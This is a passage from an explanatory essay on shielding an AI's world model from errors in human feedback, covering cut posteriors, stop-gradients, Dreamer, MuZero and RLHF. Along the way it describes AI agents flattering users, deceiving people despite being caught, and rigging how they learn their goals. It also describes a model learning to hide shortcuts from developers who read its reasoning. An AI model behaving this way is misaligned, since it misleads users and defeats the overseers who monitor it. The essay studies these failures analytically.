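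If the world model is correct, this leaves the AI ignorant but not misled. If the model is only approximately right, the AI's choices can determine what it believes. In Steinhardt's example, a straight line fitted to a curve had a slope of 1 or 5, depending on where the data came from, so an agent that chose where to collect its data would also determine the slope.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent acts in the best way according to its beliefs, and its beliefs are the ones its model allows that best fit the data its own actions produce.

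One example is an instructor who praises or criticizes students after each performance. Performances are purely random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the comments have no effect. The instructor believes that each student would repeat the same performance without the comment. If the instructor praises everyone above average and criticizes everyone below, the praised students fall from an average of 0.8 to 0, and the criticized students rise from −0.8 to 0. The instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.

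So the instructor starts to criticize some good performances too. Suppose the loss of reputation from doing so is twice the student's score. The instructor then praises only the best students, whose scores tend to drop the most next time, so praise looks even worse in the data. With these numbers, the process settles when the instructor criticizes everyone who scores below about 0.88, which is 81% of students, and believes that praise lowers the next score by about 1.4. More teaching won't correct this belief, because the results from every new class fit it.

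*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI systems that flatter users. The agent either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, and the user approves or does not. In the agent's human model, a single number θ sets both probabilities of approval, θ for flattery and 1 − θ for honesty, so the model cannot represent users who like both.

Suppose users really approve of flattery 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, and infers that honesty would get only 40%, so it keeps flattering. An agent that is always honest sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two learns to flatter only if it flatters more than 75% of the time.

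| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | Agent with the one-number model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Flatters | Flatters |
| 40% | 60% | Is honest | Is honest |
| 60% | 80% | Can get stuck on either | Is honest |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Is honest |

Even when users prefer honesty to flattery, such an agent is sure to be honest only if they approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. A cut would not change this, because the error is in the human model.

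Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six families of language models, without training them. Under many combinations of approval rates, each model chose between flattery and honesty fifty times in a row, seeing its ten most recent choices and rewards. The models were reliably honest only in the region the theory predicts. When both rates were high, some runs got stuck on flattery, and when both were low, the models kept switching. This fits the theory, but a habit of repeating whatever has just earned a reward would produce much the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that the models hold the one-number belief.

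Xu and colleagues also consider an agent that can deceive people and may get caught. Suppose successful deception is worth 10, honesty 6 and getting caught 0. Deception then has a higher expected value than honesty only if the risk of getting caught is below 40%. The real risk is 60%, but an agent whose model rules out any risk above 30% will keep deceiving people however often they catch it, while one whose model rules out any risk below 50% will always be honest.

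They conclude that developers should design what an agent can believe, which somewhat conflicts with the case for letting beliefs follow the evidence. In this example, the pessimistic range includes the truth. If it did not, the agent would be safe because of a false belief, and its designers would have had to foresee the particular temptation and work out which belief would prevent it.

### Judgements that the agent can change

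The agent can also affect the people it learns from. Dragan describes a study in which researchers used RLHF to train language models on tasks with known right answers. The training made the models' answers harder to evaluate, which made the human judgements less accurate. Evaluators rated the trained models higher even though the models performed worse.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants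 the highest reward will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the agent discovers and cannot alter. For example, if both parents are certain to agree, asking either one just reveals what they think.

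Some processes fall in between. The agent cannot push them in one direction on average but can still corrupt them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to have the two goals swapped while still playing the side the coin assigns. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is not riggable. But the agent's goal is now for its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve because the agent can lose on purpose.

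In a small grid version of the career example, there was a pile of money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. In one test, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew it. Under its rules, the two goals counted as equally likely until it asked, so going straight for the money had an expected reward of 4.9. Asking would have made "doctor" its goal, with a reward of at most 1, so the agent learned not to ask. Judged by what the parents wanted, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

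Better beliefs about the world would not have helped, because this agent already knew what its parents would say, and that knowledge made asking look like a bad idea. A cut does not prevent rigging either, because rigging works through the effect of the agent's actions on human judgements.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother and asking her. The agent can still avoid or try to influence her, but this no longer changes its goal. On the grid, an agent built this way went directly to the stethoscope. Protected beliefs about the world would be useful here because the agent needs a good world model to work out what the mother would have said.

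The remedy also requires designers to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. And it conflicts with developers' usual desire to be able to modify a learning process while it is running. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify this way will almost certainly be riggable.

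## Can the separation be built into trained neural networks?

A statistician makes a cut by deleting a factor from a formula, but a neural network has no such factor to delete. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the same weights may help it predict both floods and people's judgements. To build a cut into a network, developers have to control which data can change which weights.

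### Blocking an error signal

During training, a network makes a prediction and a loss function measures its error. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Training adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats many times.

Suppose an AI's world model is a single weight, a, its estimate of the temperature outside. Its human model is another weight, b, which is how much warmer than that the weather feels to a certain person. A thermometer reads 2 degrees and the person says it feels like 6. The designers expect b to be small, so they add a penalty for large values:

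world loss = (a − 2)²

human loss = (a + b − 6)² + b²

Training starts with a at 2 and b at 0. The world loss is already zero, but the human loss has a gradient of −8 for both weights, so raising either would reduce it. With a step size of 0.1, the first step of joint training moves a to 2.8 and b to 0.8. Further training settles at about 3.3 for a and 1.3 for b. The person's unusual sense of temperature has made the AI's estimate wrong by about 1.3 degrees, although the thermometer was right.

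A stop-gradient operator prevents this. It passes a number forward unchanged, but backpropagation treats that number as a constant:

human loss = (stop-gradient(a) + b − 6)² + b²

The human model still uses the AI's estimate of the temperature, but the human loss can no longer change that estimate. After the first step, a is still 2 and b is 0.8. Training ends with both at 2. If the thermometer is right, b should be 4, so the human model is still wrong, as expected after a cut.

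Developers can get the same result by training a on the thermometer alone, freezing it, and then training b. Kock and colleagues use stop-gradients to fit their partly cut models in one run, which they note is equivalent to fitting them in two steps. Stop-gradients let the world model keep learning from new sensor data while the human model trains. Freezing is easier to check, because anyone with access to the world model's weights can compare them before and after the human model trains.

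In *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors*, Carmona and Nicholls (2022) trained networks to approximate cut posteriors and found that it matters where developers put the stop-gradient. The obvious loss has two parts: the error in the beliefs about the trusted quantities, and the error in the beliefs about everything else, averaged over the trusted beliefs. The second part lets errors about preferences affect the trusted beliefs. If the network describes preferences badly in some states of the world, training can reduce the loss by making those states less probable.

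In the bridge example, the sensors give a 10% chance that the bridge is unsafe. Suppose the network can describe the drivers' tastes perfectly if the bridge is unsafe, but is off by a divergence of 1 nat if it is safe. The loss is then lowest when the AI puts the chance of an unsafe bridge at 23%, so the human data have changed its beliefs about the bridge even though their influence is set to zero. Carmona and Nicholls put a stop-gradient in the second part of the loss, and proved that the trusted beliefs then don't depend on the suspect data when the influence is zero.

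### Passing on samples

The temperature example carries forward one best guess, so it is a case of two-stage estimation. A cut posterior also carries forward the uncertainty. The closest formal counterpart of a frozen world model that does this comes from Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*. They call the trusted analysis "upstream" and the suspect one "downstream". Their method needs only a set of samples from the upstream posterior, without the data or the model that produced them:

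1. Take many possible states of the world from the upstream analysis.
2. Train a network that receives one of these states and produces a probability distribution over the downstream unknowns, such as people's preferences.
3. Score it by how well its distributions fit the downstream data, averaged over all the samples.

No error signal can reach the upstream model, because it takes no part in the training. The reliable method that Plummer recommended refits the downstream model for every sample, whereas here a single network learns to handle all the samples.

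Using a network can save a lot of computing time. Song and colleagues studied air pollution and deaths from heart disease in California, using published samples of the risk at different pollution levels. The downstream model had 2,737 unknowns. Refitting it for each sample took 330 hours, while using the network took 35 and gave nearly identical results. A simpler version that assumed bell-shaped distributions took under two hours but understated the uncertainty.

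They also proved that a large enough network with enough samples can approximate the cut posterior as closely as desired, if the posterior is reasonably smooth and its tails are neither too thick nor too thin. The network size used in the proof grows exponentially with the number of upstream quantities. But in practice, in a study of where medieval documents came from, the method handled 9,503 upstream quantities and was about as accurate as an earlier method that needed the upstream data.

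Song and colleagues mention the training of proprietary language models as an upstream process that outsiders can't rerun. They also argue that a widely shared upstream analysis should not change to suit one downstream study, which may be misspecified. The argument for protecting an AI's world model from its human model is similar, but using their method to do so is an extrapolation. The method also requires samples from a posterior, and an ordinary frozen network supplies only one set of predictions. Zeng and colleagues trained several networks on the same transitions, and these could serve as a few rough samples.

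### What reaches Dreamer's world model

Some AI agents already have a part that their designers call a world model. Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to predict their environment and then practise inside their own predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has three networks. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses what to do.

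DreamerV3's world model does not learn from observations alone. Its prediction loss is

−log P(observation) − log P(reward) − log P(whether the episode continues)

The second term trains the network's internal description of the world to help predict reward, and the critic's errors also shape that description. If the rewards came from human ratings, a rating error could therefore alter how the agent represents its surroundings.

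On 14 tasks, the researchers tested one version of DreamerV3 in which the reward and value signals could not shape the internal description, and another in which the signal from reconstructing observations could not. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. This suggests that building a cut into such an agent to block the reward signal would reduce its performance fairly little. But the tasks had ordinary game and control rewards, and the researchers measured performance, not whether the world model's beliefs were true.

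DreamerV3 already contains stop-gradients, but they don't prevent rewards from shaping how the network describes what it sees. One part of its loss trains the predictor to match the network's description of what it has just seen, with that description held constant. Another part, with a tenth of the weight, holds the prediction constant and makes the description easier to predict. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three recent designs based on Dreamer and keeps both the stop-gradients and the reward loss. To tell whether a stop-gradient in an agent's code shields the world model from rewards, one has to trace which signals it blocks.

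Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, comes closer to a cut. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its three phases of training. First, the world model learned to predict video, some of which came with a record of the player's actions. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the same network to predict actions and rewards while still training it to predict video. In the last phase, they froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train only two small networks attached to it, one for choosing actions and one for estimating value.

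A cut would fail in the second phase, because the network has to predict what a player will do and what reward will follow, and errors in those predictions can change the weights it uses to predict the world. Continuing the video training limits this damage but doesn't rule it out, much as a high λ kept the dynamics close to the recorded transitions in Wei and colleagues' work.

Dreamer 4 has a second barrier, which controls information instead of error signals. Special inputs tell the network which task it is doing. The parts that choose actions can read everything else, but the parts that predict video cannot read the task. The researchers call this crucial because the future should depend on what the agent does, not on its goal. Otherwise, the network might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, which is similar to the optimism about luck in control as inference.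 The barrier does not stop error signals from changing shared weights, so the two kinds of protection are not interchangeable.

In a footnote, the researchers add that training the whole network in the last phase, instead of freezing part of it, improves performance slightly but takes more compute and requires them to keep applying the earlier losses. Developers who care mostly about performance may therefore train the whole network when they have enough compute.

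### A world model made for winning

MuZero, an agent that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules, takes the opposite approach. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how its model was trained to predict only the reward, the value of a position, and the move that a search would recommend, not the next image or board. The model's internal state need not match the true state of the environment, and Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the agent is free to invent whatever rules lead to the most accurate planning.

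| System and stage | What can change the world model's weights |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Observations, rewards, episode endings and value estimates |
| Dreamer 4, pretraining | Video, some of it with recorded actions |
| Dreamer 4, fine-tuning | Video, recorded actions and rewards |
| Dreamer 4, reinforcement learning | Nothing |
| MuZero | Rewards, value estimates and the moves its search prefers |

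The theory behind MuZero's approach is called value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a chosen set of goals and ways of acting, whatever else it gets wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as a deliberate, task-relevant misspecification. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for arriving. A flood and a parade both block the road, so its model can treat them as the same thing without getting the values wrong. Such a model couldn't provide flood warnings if the robot's owner later asked for them.

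As the set of goals and ways of acting grows, fewer models remain value-equivalent, until only the true dynamics are left. Broad enough training could therefore make even this kind of model accurate. But if the rewards come from people, the model's accuracy depends on what people notice. Raters who can't tell a sound bridge from one with a painted-over crack will reward both equally, so their ratings alone don't train a model to tell them apart. A model also trained to predict sensor readings might learn the difference if the crack affects those readings.

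Planning with a value-equivalent model can make the model seem more accurate than it is. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the agent would get. The predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but less accurate over longer ones and for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

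MuZero normally searches mostly among moves it already tends to make. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse than planning with the true model in Cart Pole. The guidance had been keeping the search in states where the learned model was accurate.

These experiments used real game scores, so they do not show how human errors would affect such a model. He and colleagues did not run the same tests on Dreamer. They suggest that training on observations might generalize better when data are scarce, but leave that to future work. Their results show that a part labelled "dynamics" can help an agent win without reliably predicting what would happen if the agent did something else.

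### One network for facts and answers

Most chatbots do not have a separate world model. A single network stores facts about chemistry, predicts what people will write, and chooses the next word of its reply. It first learns from human testimony, so even the stage developers might want to trust depends on people's judgement. RLHF then trains the same network on ratings, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Unless developers freeze some of the weights, the rating signal can change any of them, including those that store knowledge of the world.

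There is a simple formula for where this training would end up if it worked perfectly:

P_trained(answer) ∝ P_base(answer) × exp(reward / τ)

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as the joint posterior, with the reward factor in place of the feedback term. Suppose a user insists that a bridge is safe, although it has failed an inspection. The base model has a 20% chance of agreeing and an 80% chance of correcting the user. If agreeing earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting the user, and τ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to 65%.

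The network may have come to believe that the bridge is safe, or it may still represent the bridge as unsafe but have learned that agreeing is rewarded. The formula describes only what the model writes, so it fits both explanations.

The distinction is less clear when the model writes about events instead of answering someone. Before RLHF, training pushes a language model to match its probabilities to how often one piece of text follows another. The reward factor breaks this match unless all continuations earn the same reward. One model trained this way became known for steering unrelated text towards wedding parties. A model with a similar bias towards happy endings might assign too high a probability to a successful inspection when continuing an engineer's report. Someone who used the model to forecast inspections would then get the wrong answer, whether one calls the problem a false belief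 or a habit of writing cheerful text.

The sycophancy results from Shapira and colleagues are evidence that the pressure exists, but they concern reward models and don't show what a chatbot trained on those rewards would believe. The study Dragan described is more relevant because the chatbots' own answers got worse while their ratings rose. But that result also fits both readings, since the chatbots could have lost knowledge or learned to present weak answers persuasively.

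A single answer is also a poor measure of what a model believes. In Dragan's example, a model reversed its verdict when it could say only yes or no.

A better test would compare the same model before and after it trains on ratings. Researchers could ask it about facts with known answers, both neutrally and after a user has stated a mistaken opinion. Before the training, they could also fit a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones using only the network's internal activity, and check whether it still works afterwards. If the trained model gave wrong answers only after users stated mistaken opinions, and the probe still worked, the training would seem to have changed mainly the model's answers. If the model also got neutral questions and forecasts wrong, and the probe failed, a change in belief would be more likely. Even a working probe would be limited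 evidence, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour.

Developers can get partial protection by freezing the base model's weights and training a small number of added ones. This preserves what the base model learned, but the added weights can still change what the combined system says. Keeping the base model as a separate forecaster and consulting it directly would be more useful. Developers who use the usual penalty for departing from the base model already need its probabilities to calculate that penalty. However, a base model predicts what people would write, including their mistakes, so a frozen copy is protected from the raters' errors but not from errors in its training text.

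### A penalty in the wrong place

A training signal can also cross a boundary by accident. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer means to penalize a model for taking shortcuts in its work, but mistakenly applies the penalty to the written reasoning too. The model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

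Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning alone would see an improvement either way.

Written reasoning is text that the network produces, not a world model, so a model could stop mentioning shortcuts without changing any of its beliefs about its tasks. But the misplaced penalty would spoil the evidence that developers normally use to notice a problem, and the same could happen with a cut. If ratings affected an AI's reports about the world, its developers could not use those reports to check whether its beliefs were still sound.

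A stop-gradient between the reasoning text and the answer may not be enough to keep a penalty on answers from affecting the reasoning. The same weights produce both, so training on the penalty could still change the reasoning indirectly.

### Would a capable learner undo the separation?

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether a capable learner would find a way around the barrier even if developers got every stop-gradient right. Their dispute began with a different design, in which an agent has two world models. One learns from observations. The other is a copy that the designers edit to be wrong in some useful way, and the agent plans with this copy. For example, the designers might fix a customer's gender at a neutral value so that a sales agent can't take it into account.

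Critics objected that the first model would learn to compensate for the edit. Suppose the edit always subtracts 2 degrees from the temperature. If the agent earns more when it plans with the right temperature, the first model could learn to report 4 degrees when it is actually 2, and the edited copy would then be correct.

Defenders of the design reply that this kind of compensation requires two conditions. First, a learner must be able to reverse the edit in advance. It can do so if the edit subtracts 2, but not if the edit overwrites the temperature with a fixed value, because whatever the first model reports will be lost. Second, something must reward the first model for the distortion. If that model learns only from observations, reporting 4 degrees makes its predictions worse, and training will correct it. The defenders accept that compensation is harder to rule out in agents with no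 separately trained world model, or when somebody is deliberately trying to defeat the edit.

In one exchange, a critic accepted that an edit which really erases the information gives the learner no incentive to compensate, but worried that designers might not be able to find all of that information, because networks often spread a piece of knowledge over many weights. The designers would have to test the agent's behaviour to see whether the edit had worked.

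This reply applies well to a cut made with a stop-gradient. The temperature estimate stays at 2 degrees however large the human loss becomes, because no training signal rewards changing it. The reply does not apply to MuZero, where every part of the model is trained on the same loss and the internal state can represent whatever helps the agent win.

A broader version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that weights labelled "world model" or "preferences" need not contain what their labels describe if developers train the system to predict people as accurately as possible. With enough capacity, the system may reduce its prediction error most by simulating the person in detail, bypassing the simple human model the designers intended. A stop-gradient keeps this simulation out of the world model's weights, but the human model can still develop a second, hidden model of the world.

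In the bridge example, the rumour could affect the agent's actions without changing its official beliefs. A large human model might learn to predict detours by representing the bridge as dangerous. The official world model would still put the risk at 10%, but the agent would plan using the values that the human model supplied, and those would make crossing look as bad as if the bridge were about to collapse.

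Designers could make this less likely by keeping the human model small or limiting what it can see, but the system would then understand people less well. Another suggestion is to leave the form of the parts open and choose the model that best balances simplicity and accuracy. This removes the training pressure to encode knowledge in ways that evade an artificial restriction, but as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, simplicity is not enough to identify what people want.

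Even with a stop-gradient, human judgements can also influence the world model through the developers' choices. If a company trains twenty world models on sensor data alone, builds an agent around each, and keeps the one whose agent gets the best ratings, the ratings have helped to choose the world model even though no error signal has crossed the boundary. A single choice among twenty conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, far less than training on the ratings could, but the effect can build up if the company does this for every new version. To detect it, the developers would need to test the chosen model's forecasts on sensor data that were not used in training or selection.
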